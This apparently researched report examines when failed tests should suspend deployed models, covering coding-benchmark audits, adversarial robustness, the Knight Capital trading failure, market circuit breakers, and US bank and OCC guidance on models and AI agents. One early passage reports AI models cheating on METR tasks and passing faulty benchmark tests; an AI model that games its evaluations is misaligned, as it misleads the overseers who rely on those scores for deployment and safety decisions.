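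OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. It then audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Human-supervised software found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at most 70% are sound, so the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They may have passed some of these because the tests were too lax to catch an incomplete repair. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the software's figure was 4.1%. OpenAI says it uses results like these to inform decisions about deployment and safety, so errors in a benchmark can affect whether it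 releases a model.

The rule for scoring a test can distort the result even more than faulty tasks can. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR did not consider the figures robust. A gate with a 100-hour threshold would pass or fail the model on the same runs, depending only on how cheating was scored.

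An organisation has to decide in advance whether to count cheating as failure or success, just as it has to set the threshold in advance. Counting it as failure is safer when the gate tests whether a model is good enough for a job, but counting it as success is safer when the gate tests whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous.

### Failures that outsiders provoke

If failures in live use can trigger a shutdown, a competitor, a fraudster or a protester could feed a model difficult inputs to get it switched off. Outsiders have caused a withdrawal before. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) recall in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Microsoft was right to withdraw it, but it is unclear whether the users wanted that result.

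An organisation can make shutdowns harder to provoke by counting failures separately for each customer, so that one source can't exceed the limit alone. It can also block a suspicious source first and suspend the model only if the failure also appears on data that outsiders can't influence. These precautions slow the response to a real failure, so they are better suited to a model that recommends films than to one that controls machinery. The fallback has to withstand attack too, because someone may trigger the suspension to face a weaker replacement.

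### What the remedies cost

Hiding the test items prevents developers from tuning to them. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, an approach it calls "resource-intensive". But secrecy also makes faults in the tests harder to find. OpenAI could audit both coding benchmarks because it could read the tests, whereas a developer who fails a hidden test can't tell whether the model or the test was wrong. Giving the items to an auditor who builds no models would help find these faults. Like ease.ml/ci's test sets, hidden items also become less reliable with repeated use, even if no one tries to game them.

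Regularly replacing test items limits memorisation and keeps the test from becoming less reliable as quickly through reuse. But a new model may then score lower only because the new items are harder. Running the old model on the new items shows whether the items are harder or the new model is less robust, but it requires a second test.

Independent testers exposed both Volkswagen's software and the inflated defence scores. Expert reviewers had accepted all the defences for publication, so reading a developer's report is not a substitute for running the test. Tramèr and colleagues could re-test all 13 because the original researchers had released their code or supplied it on request. A company that sells its model may be less willing to share it, especially if it fears that the tester could leak it.

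Adaptive evaluation is the hardest of these remedies to build into an automatic gate. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate it, because a skilled person has to study each defence, and no single attack would have worked on all 13. The result therefore depends partly on who the tester is and how long they spend. An organisation can still decide in advance how large a perturbation to permit, what the attacker knows and how many days the test lasts, and leave the method to the tester. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, and a cap on testing days is such a limit. But testing has to end at some point, so a pass should mean only that a competent tester didn't break the model in the time available.

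It is reasonable to stop strengthening an attack when further effort barely lowers the model's accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the length of the search against one defence and repeated it from ten starting points, accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. They took this as one sign that their estimate was close to the truth.

Software can detect some broken tests. Accuracy should fall to zero when the tester may change an image without limit. One of the 13 papers reported nearly 40% accuracy even when the attack could move every pixel by half its full range. That is enough to turn every photograph into the same grey square, and a classifier can't score above 10% on identical images drawn from ten equally common categories. The original researchers had cited the fall in accuracy under stronger attacks as evidence that their defence was genuine. A gate should treat a result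 like this as "unknown", not as a pass.

### Whether an adversarial score should stop a model

Raff and colleagues question whether most organisations need robust models. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, and that a robust model is as accurate on attacks as on normal inputs. Suppose an ordinary model gets 95% of normal inputs right, and 1% of all inputs are attacks. It then gets 0.99 × 95% = 94.05% of all inputs right. To match that, a robust model's accuracy on normal inputs can be at most 0.95 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

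This assumes that all errors cost the same, which Raff and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, q the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error. Rearranging their break-even condition gives

largest acceptable loss of accuracy = kqA ÷ (1 − q + kq)

If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can be 8.7 points less accurate and still break even. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the acceptable loss of accuracy shrinks to about a tenth of a point. These figures leave out training, which Raff and colleagues estimate takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model.

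Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers usually have easier options. Someone who can alter a medical scan unnoticed could alter the patient's record instead. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a tax office's facial recognition and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and sign with a cryptographic key, which makes the robustness of the face model much less important.

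They base their estimates of how often attacks happen largely on judgement and eight case studies. They suggest auditing a random sample of predictions to measure the rate, since organisations that don't look for attacks won't record many. If 1,000 audited inputs include no attacks, the organisation can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.3% of all inputs, provided that its auditors would recognise one. Even a correct estimate can go out of date, because attackers may turn to the model once other routes become harder.

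Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to many others. They also consider robust models one of the few options for antivirus software, because attackers can buy a copy and study it for as long as they like.

For most other organisations, a bad adversarial score is a poor reason to suspend a model automatically. The score may well be correct, since one successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is. If attacks are rare and the fallback is less accurate, suspension does more harm than it avoids even when the test is right, so H (the net harm that suspension avoids, in the first section's cost rule) is negative. An earlier version of the model would probably fail the same test too.

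The score is more useful when combined with evidence of an attack. A company could decide in advance to keep a model with a poor score in service under normal conditions, but to restrict or suspend it immediately after a confirmed attack or theft of the model. Theft is a reasonable trigger because it gives attackers the full knowledge that these tests assume. In one study that Raff and colleagues cite, attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full knowledge.

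A good adversarial score needs more caution, especially when a company uses it to justify returning a suspended model to service. In a survey that Raff and colleagues cite, only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to work on robust models. Companies without such staff will probably rely on fixed attacks, which make a model look more robust than it is.

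## Trading algorithms: kill switches and market circuit breakers

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because it took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. The program was an order router that followed fixed rules, not a machine learning model, and the failure had nothing to do with a robustness test. Knight had no automatic limit to stop the router and no plan telling staff when to disconnect it.

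### One server out of eight

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, Knight was preparing its router for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg.

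Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, a staged rollout like Meta's. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody else checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached that server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. The router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

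From 8:01 that morning until trading began at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading went wrong, the technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. Before anyone understood the fault, the team attempted a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well, which made the losses worse.

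### Why no limit stopped the router

Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions ($3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short). At that morning's average pace, the router would have passed $2 million in under a second.

Senior staff saw the account growing at the opening. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Another control capped the price of each order but didn't cover orders received before the market opened, which included all 212. One of Knight's trading groups had a system that automatically shut down some strategies if they lost too much money, but the router had no such shutdown.

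The cost rule from the first section strongly favours an automatic stop here. If the loss grew in step with the position, each minute cost about $10 million, and a stop after five minutes would have saved some $400 million. If a needless stop would have cost $1 million in delayed orders and lost business, stopping is worthwhile when more than about one alarm in 400 is real. A broker also has a good signal, because it knows immediately and exactly how many shares a customer ordered and how many it has bought. Hospitals and lenders rarely have such favourable odds or such a good signal. The closest parallel in machine learning is probably an AI agent that makes payments or sends messages, since its operator can count and cap those actions without judging whether each was wise.

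### What the rules require

The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), was already in force to guard against this kind of failure. It requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, as well as orders that look duplicated or exceed sensible limits on price and size. The broker chooses the thresholds. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

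Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. The SEC found that in the first review Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading, and it repaired only that system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

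The European Union's rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU, and that version still contained the requirements below in June 2026.

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm that places orders, it must test it away from the live market. The tests must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off when necessary. A person named by senior management authorises the release. Every year the firm assesses its own systems in a report that senior management must approve. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six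 months.

The doubled-volume test measures capacity, so a router that sends millions of mistaken orders quickly and without crashing would pass. The test in stressed markets is closer to a robustness test, because it can show whether an algorithm still makes acceptable decisions when prices behave unusually. But RTS 6 sets no pass mark for it, and failing it doesn't activate the controls that stop a live algorithm, because those respond to what the algorithm is doing in the market.

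| Control | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price, value, volume and messages | An order or message over the limit | Blocks the order or message |
| Execution throttle | A set number of repeated executions | Disables the system until a designated person re-enables it |
| Real-time alert | Signs of unexpected trading | Warns staff within five seconds |
| Kill function | A decision to use it in an emergency | Cancels any or all orders not yet executed |

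The throttle is the clearest example in this group of automatic suspension followed by a human decision about reinstatement. The kill function must be able to cancel orders immediately, but the rules don't require it to trigger automatically.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published non-binding guidance on these controls in February 2026, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted a review. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks. A trader may override a soft block, preferably by a deliberate step such as retyping the order. A trader can't override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, and changing its limits requires a review that involves risk and compliance staff. RTS 6 does let a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional cases, but only for a specific trade, after the risk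 function has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

The guidance also covers Knight's exact fault. Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders of 100. Each is within a limit of 500 shares per order, however many the router sends. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the running total against the parent order, which would stop the router after the tenth child order.

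ESMA says firms should consider retesting machine learning algorithms after changes such as retraining, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Firms should also count how often their controls are triggered.

### What the British regulator found

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money were applying the UK version of RTS 6. It reports that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that, at many of them, an order that breached a limit couldn't leave the firm's own servers.

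Testing was weaker. Some firms simulated too narrow a range of market conditions, and those that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations. In some cases nobody had written down who owned the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two firms to formally attest to their progress.

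The review relied on documents, data requests and meetings, so "adequate" describes how the controls were designed and managed more than how they would perform in a crisis. The pattern still makes sense, because a limit on order size works whether or not anyone foresaw the fault, while a simulation covers only the conditions its designers included. A firm with good limits can get by with poor testing for a while, and may then have little reason to improve it.

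### China's four-day circuit breaker

A kill function stops one firm's orders, while a circuit breaker stops trading across a whole market when prices move too far. China's stock exchanges began using a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day.

The index fell 5% that same afternoon and reached 7% less than ten minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and reached 7% about two minutes after the pause, so investors had less than 15 minutes of trading all day. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the mechanism that evening, saying it had done more harm than good and had produced a "magnet effect".

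The magnet effect is the claim that traders hurry to sell as a known threshold gets closer, and so push the price into it. Suppose an investor expects to get a 1% better price by selling slowly, but would lose 4% if a halt trapped them first. If q is the probability of a halt, selling at once is better when

q × 4 > (1 − q) × 1, or q > 0.2

The investor waits while q, the probability of a trading halt, is below 20% and sells immediately once it is higher. Selling lowers the price, which raises q for everyone else and may push it past other investors' own limits. China's circuit breaker made this more likely because the threshold for pausing trading was so close to the threshold for closing the market for the day. Anyone trading after the first pause knew that a further fall of about two percentage points would lock them in until the next day.

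*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in theory that traders may bring their sales forward and so make a halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a further mechanism, in which investors who have borrowed to buy shares must cut their debts before a halt because they couldn't sell during one. That leaves more pessimistic investors to set the price. In the model, volatility rises sharply near the threshold, and so does the chance of reaching it. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions.

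Other evidence is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied Taiwan, where each share could move only a set percentage in a day. Prices accelerated clearly towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one, which doesn't fit well with a theory about panic selling. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no magnet effect in Spain, perhaps because reaching a limit there led only to a short auction, and traders don't rush to avoid an interruption of a few minutes.

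The United States has wider gaps between its thresholds. Trading pauses when the market falls 7% and 13%, and closes at 20%. The market's fall reached 7% on four days in March 2020 but never reached 13%. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the pauses seemed to have calmed trading without causing harm, though the group included exchanges that run the system.

The evidence from China is inconclusive. The breaker operated for four days and halted trading on two of them, when investors were also worried about a falling currency and the coming end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Shanghai's main index also fell by more than 5% on 11 January and more than 6% on 26 January, when no circuit breaker was in place. The speed of the fall after each pause suggests a magnet effect, but the breaker probably hastened a fall that had other causes.

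The effect should be weaker for most machine learning models than in markets, where each hurried sale moves the price closer to the threshold. If a lender announces that it will suspend a credit model at a certain error rate, brokers may rush in applications that the model is likely to approve by mistake. Doctors, however, gain nothing by hurrying to use a sepsis alert before it is switched off. The risk is greatest when users profit from the model's errors and can see the trigger approaching. An organisation can still set the threshold in advance without showing outsiders the live score.

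### Open positions and simultaneous stops

Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades. If Knight had used a kill switch after five minutes, it would still have held roughly $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the morning's average pace, and would have had to close them at whatever prices it could get. The European Commission's rules therefore require firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. Suspending other kinds of models also leaves earlier decisions to deal with. For example, a lender that stops using a faulty credit model still has the loans it approved with that model, and has to decide which of them to review.

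A stop that is sensible for one firm can do harm when many firms make it at once. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how many automated trading systems paused because prices had moved so suddenly. Each firm was protecting itself against bad data or large losses. But these firms were many of the market's buyers, and with so few left, some shares traded for a penny. The report also describes a pause that helped. The exchange for stock index futures stopped trading in its main contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. That pause stopped both buying and selling, whereas the firms' separate decisions removed buyers while the selling continued.

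The more companies need a fallback at once, the less capacity it has for each. If one of 20 equal suppliers stops, the other 19 each take on about 5% more work, but if 15 stop, the remaining five must each do four times as much as before. Companies that use the same supplier's model, with the same test and trigger, would all suspend it on the same day. Each may have tested its backup, such as a rival supplier or a pool of temporary staff, only on the assumption that no other company would need it at the same time.

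## United States banks: from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2 and the 2026 framework for generative AI

A lender can't detect a bad credit model as quickly as Knight could have detected its faulty router, because borrowers take months to default. American banks therefore rely less on automatic stops than on staff whose job is to question models and limit their use. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described how this should work in guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, and in November the OCC issued a separate framework aimed mainly at generative AI. All three documents let the bank decide whether a failed test should switch a model off automatically.

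### How the process works

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) traces model risk to two causes. A model may be wrong, or a bank may use a sound model for something it wasn't built to do. The guidance describes a process meant to catch both problems.

A bank starts with an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry lists the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs (which may come from other models), where its outputs go, who is responsible for it and when its next validation is due. The bank then decides how material each model is, meaning how much depends on it. A model that sets the terms of $5 billion of mortgages gets more scrutiny than one that forecasts how many people will visit a branch.

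Validation is an examination of a model's design, data and results, normally by people who neither built nor use it. Banks run robustness tests during validation. In sensitivity analysis, the tester changes the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply. In a stress test, the tester feeds the model extreme values. Under the 2011 guidance, if the model proves unreliable in some conditions, managers should consider changing it, relying on it less, limiting its use or building another. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should forbid the model's use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until someone resolves them.

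Validation achieves little if the bank ignores the results, so the agencies ask for "effective challenge", which depends on the challenger's incentives, competence and influence. A bonus that rises with loan volume gives a validator the wrong incentive, and validators have no influence if senior managers always overrule them. The agencies suggest looking for cases in which validation changed a model or its use, which are better evidence of effective challenge than an organisation chart.

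The sentence most relevant to switching models off is "Control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models", where control staff are the employees who control model risk. They may also let a model skip the usual validation temporarily, subject to safeguards such as a deadline and limits on its use.

Once a model is in service, the bank compares its forecasts with actual outcomes and checks whether the errors stay within preset thresholds. For a model that predicts events a year or more away, the agencies also want early-warning measures, such as the share of new borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. Banks should also track how often staff override the model, as when a loan officer approves an applicant the model rejected. If overrides are frequent, or if staff are right more often than the model, the model probably needs revision.

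Banks often respond to a known weakness in a model with an overlay, an adjustment to the model's output. If a model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default and the bank has reason to expect 5%, it can add a percentage point and keep using the model. Overlays are quick, but the agencies warn that banks should still repair the model, and that an adjustment that was cautious at first may not stay cautious. The Federal Reserve's cover letter to the guidance, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), lists both adjustments and restrictions on use as steps senior managers can take. Internal auditors then check whether everyone followed the process, including any limits on a model's use.

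### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of these elements but describes them as sound practice, whereas the earlier guidance mostly set them out as things banks should do.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
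| Results outside the bank's thresholds | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |
| Significant deficiencies found in validation | No use, or very tight constraints, until resolved | No equivalent instruction |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency varies |
| Control staff's authority to restrict use | Stated | Not stated, though challengers need the standing to bring about change |
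| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |

The new guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, for example because of an urgent business need. Sound practice is then to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to choose controls such as closer monitoring or limits on use. The 2011 text also allowed early use when a lack of data or a similar obstacle made validation impossible beforehand. Urgency is harder for an outsider to check than a lack of data, because almost any business manager can call a need urgent.

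The agencies also state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They also cite existing regulations there for the general principle, so banks already had this protection before April 2026.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but still covers other machine learning models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

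### A credit model fails its monthly test

The bank, people and figures in this example are invented. A bank uses a model to approve or reject applications for personal loans. Every month an analyst compares the latest applicants' scores with the scores of the people whose data the developers used. She divides the scores into five bands and calculates the population stability index, a common measure of distribution shift in lending:

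index = sum over all bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

| Score band | Share then | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 20% | 38% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 20% | 24% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 20% | 17% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 0.04 |
| 5 (safest) | 20% | 9% | 0.09 |
| Total | | | 0.26 |

The bank's limit is 0.25, so the test fails. This alerts the head of model risk, who has two working days to decide what to do. If she misses the deadline, automatic approvals stop until she decides.

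An analyst on the validation team handles the triage and first rules out a data fault, such as missing incomes or a change of units. He then splits the month's 5,000 applicants by source and finds that half came through a comparison website the bank had just joined. The index is 1.12 for the website's applicants and 0.01 for everyone else. So the bank has started using the model on people it wasn't built for, which is the second of the two causes of model risk in the 2011 guidance.

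The model may still be right, because the website's applicants may simply be riskier, and a good model would give them low scores. It will take a year to find out how many default. In the meantime, the analyst compares the model's predictions for the 500 website applicants it approved with a credit bureau's. The model predicted that 4% would default and the bureau predicts 7%, while for other approved applicants both predict about 4%. The bureau could be mistaken, but its higher figure is plausible because website applicants type in their own income, whereas branch staff check payslips.

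The head of model risk restricts the model, which may no longer approve website applicants but still handles everyone else. The head of personal lending, who owns the model, then activates the fallback the bank approved before launch. Underwriters decide the website applications and check incomes themselves. Each underwriter can handle 20 applications a day, or 420 in a month of 21 working days, so the bank needs six of them. Suspending the model for all 5,000 applicants would have required twelve.

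The website favours lenders that answer within minutes, so the head of lending asks for an override to let the model keep approving website loans of up to $2,000. She can't grant this herself because her pay depends on the volume of lending. A committee chaired by the chief risk officer allows it for 30 days and no more than 200 loans, which caps the lending at $400,000. If the bureau is right, the extra three percentage points of defaults would cost about $12,000 even if the bank recovered nothing.

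The head of lending records the restriction, the override and its expiry date in the inventory. The analyst files his data and reasoning, and the head of model risk signs the decision. She also orders a review of the 500 loans the model approved before the test ran. Those loans should produce about 15 more defaults than the model predicted.

Meanwhile the developers recalibrate the model and add a check on stated incomes. For three months the old and new versions both score every website application while the underwriters make the decisions. The 2011 guidance recommends this kind of side-by-side comparison. Under that guidance, an adjusted model that can't beat the original probably needs further changes. But the bank sees repayments only from applicants the underwriters approved, who may be safer than those the model would have approved alone. The head of model risk therefore reinstates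 the model with a cap on loan size and an overlay on its predictions, and keeps both in place until the bank has a full year of repayments. Later, internal auditors check that the override ended after 30 days.

### Why the trigger needs validation too

The monthly test detected the problem partly by luck. If the website had sent 500 applicants instead of 2,500, with the same mix of scores, the index for all applicants would have been 0.05 and the test would have passed, even though the index for the website's applicants would still have been 1.12. The bank can fix this by testing applicants from each source separately.

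The result also depends on how the analyst draws the bands. If she had used three bands, merging the two riskiest and the two safest, the same month's index would have been 0.22 and the model would have passed. Anyone who can redraw the bands can therefore pass a failing model without changing the model or the threshold.

The index can also miss concept drift. Suppose unemployment rises and borrowers at every score become twice as likely to default, but their applications look the same as before. The scores don't change, so the index stays near zero while the model underestimates default risk by half.

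A bank can discover these weaknesses by validating the trigger as it would any other model. The validator replays several years of monthly data and counts the alarms that came before a real loss of accuracy and the losses of accuracy that came without an alarm. The trigger also needs its own inventory entry, listing its threshold, bands, comparison data and the models it can stop. Its owner should work outside the lending business, and nobody should be able to change its settings without leaving a record.

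The 2011 definition of a model supports this approach. It covers quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, and its examples include measuring compliance with internal limits and maintaining a bank's formal controls. The narrower 2026 definition covers only "complex" methods and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank could reasonably argue that a five-line sum in a spreadsheet falls outside it. Under the guidance, banks should still work out suitable controls for tools it doesn't cover, but a bank that takes the narrow reading may validate its credit model carefully without ever examining the test used to decide whether the model stays on.

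### What else stops when a model stops

A credit score usually has several uses. In the invented bank, one model uses the predicted probability of default to set interest rates, another to forecast losses, and a third to decide which late payers to call first. Underwriters approve or reject applicants but don't produce a probability, so the restriction leaves these three models without that input for website customers.

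Suppose the underwriters approve 300 website loans averaging $8,000, and the bank loses 60% of a loan when the borrower defaults. The expected loss is

300 × $8,000 × 0.6 × probability of default

The expected loss is $57,600 at 4% and $100,800 at the bureau's 7%. If the forecasting software treats a missing probability as zero, it calculates an expected loss of $0 without raising an alert, and the bank reports its riskiest new loans as its safest.

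The simplest remedy is to stop the credit model from approving website applicants but let it continue to score them, with the bank multiplying its probabilities by 1.75 (7% ÷ 4%) before passing them on. That works if the model is only too optimistic. If its data feed is corrupt, every downstream model and the fallback need values from a different source. The underwriters were a good fallback because they verified incomes. A simpler scoring formula that relied on the incomes typed into the website would have produced the same error.

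Suspending one model can also lead to restrictions on another. The interest-rate model has its own monthly shift test, and its inputs change suddenly when people take over choosing the customers. If that test also fails and triggers a restriction, a single fault has put two models out of service. The owner of each downstream model therefore has to know about a suspension before it starts, so that staff can tell its effects from a new problem.

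An inventory makes this possible only if it records where each model's output goes. The 2011 guidance calls for that record and for developers to test how a model's results affect other models. The 2026 version still advises banks to consider dependencies among models, but lets them decide what the inventory should contain.

### Proportionate relief or a weaker hold

The agencies justify the 2026 revision as a way to match effort to risk. For example, a bank that spends three working days a year reviewing each of its 1,000 models uses 3,000 days, or about 14 people working full time. If 700 of the models matter little and the bank reviews those every three years, the total falls to 1,600 days. The bank could tighten its control over the 300 models that could do real damage by using the other 1,400 days to test them. Smaller banks already had some relief. The OCC said in 2025 that its guidance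 didn't require community banks to validate models every year, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, its 2017 version of the 2011 text, generally excluded banks with less than $1 billion in assets.

But nothing in the new guidance makes a bank use the saved time that way. It can simply employ fewer validators.

The other objection is that SR 26-2 weakens the authority of control staff inside the bank. Under SR 11-7, a head of model risk who wanted to restrict a profitable model could show the head of lending supervisory guidance that said control staff should have that power. Now she has to rely on the bank's own policy. Supervisors can still intervene if poor model management becomes an unsafe or unsound practice, but by then the bank may already have used the model to make loans.

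How much the revision weakened oversight depends on how banks used the old guidance, and neither version includes data on how often control staff restricted a model or how often managers overruled them. A bank that wrote the 2011 powers into its own policies can keep them. The risk is greatest at banks where model risk staff were already weak, because they needed outside support most. As written, the revision reduces supervisors' control over failing models, but it may still be an improvement for banks that were wasting effort on trivial ones. Keeping the annual review optional for minor models while restoring the two sentences on significant deficiencies and control staff would have provided most of the relief with little loss of oversight.

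### Generative AI and agents

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that by excluding generative AI the agencies left bankers to sort out the risks for themselves. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). By the middle of the year, examiners were already asking banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*.

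On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in normal business. The title is misleading because, under an executive order, federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. The framework therefore covers ordinary chatbots and payment agents.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, and that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The main principle is that controls may need to be stronger where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. In the OCC's example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions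 may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. That agent might fall outside SR 26-2, because its rules involve no statistical theory.

The framework includes four illustrative tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), Tier 1 (critical) includes real-time credit decisions, and Tier 2 (high) includes AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative. Tier 4 is for tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data. Examiners can consider whether an action is reversible, how independently the system acts, how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can explain its output. The framework has no compulsory scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And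 Agentic Systems* (2026). A Tier 1 rating therefore doesn't oblige a bank to install a kill switch.

The framework suggests kill switches for agents, along with narrow permissions, rate limits (caps on how many actions an agent can take in a given time), circuit breakers that interrupt the agent when it crosses a limit, and tested fallbacks. The reason, according to the National Law Review, is that an agent can do harm while working normally in a technical sense, which is how Knight's router failed.

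The purpose statement may be the most useful idea for an automatic trigger. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as a document that sets out, in terms the bank can test, what an agent may do and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may treat anything outside those limits as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. If an agent may answer questions about fees but not refund them, a single refund can trigger a suspension before anyone works out whether the customer deserved the money. Such a trigger can't catch a credit model's bad approvals, because approving loans is the model's job and the bank learns only later which approvals were mistakes. It also misses an agent that quotes the wrong fee, because the agent is still acting within its permissions.

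Human oversight can also fail simply because the reviewer has too little time. The framework distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who watches the system and can step in. For both, it raises the question of whether the person has the knowledge, authority and time to stop the system. An employee who has to approve 600 actions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, with no breaks, and will approve many of them without properly checking them.

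Validation before launch is also less informative for these systems because their answers vary from one run to the next and a supplier can change the underlying model after the bank has tested it. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a check at a single point in time may not be enough. To have the kind of control it has over its own models, a bank therefore needs notice of the supplier's changes and a contractual right to restrict or stop the supplier's system.

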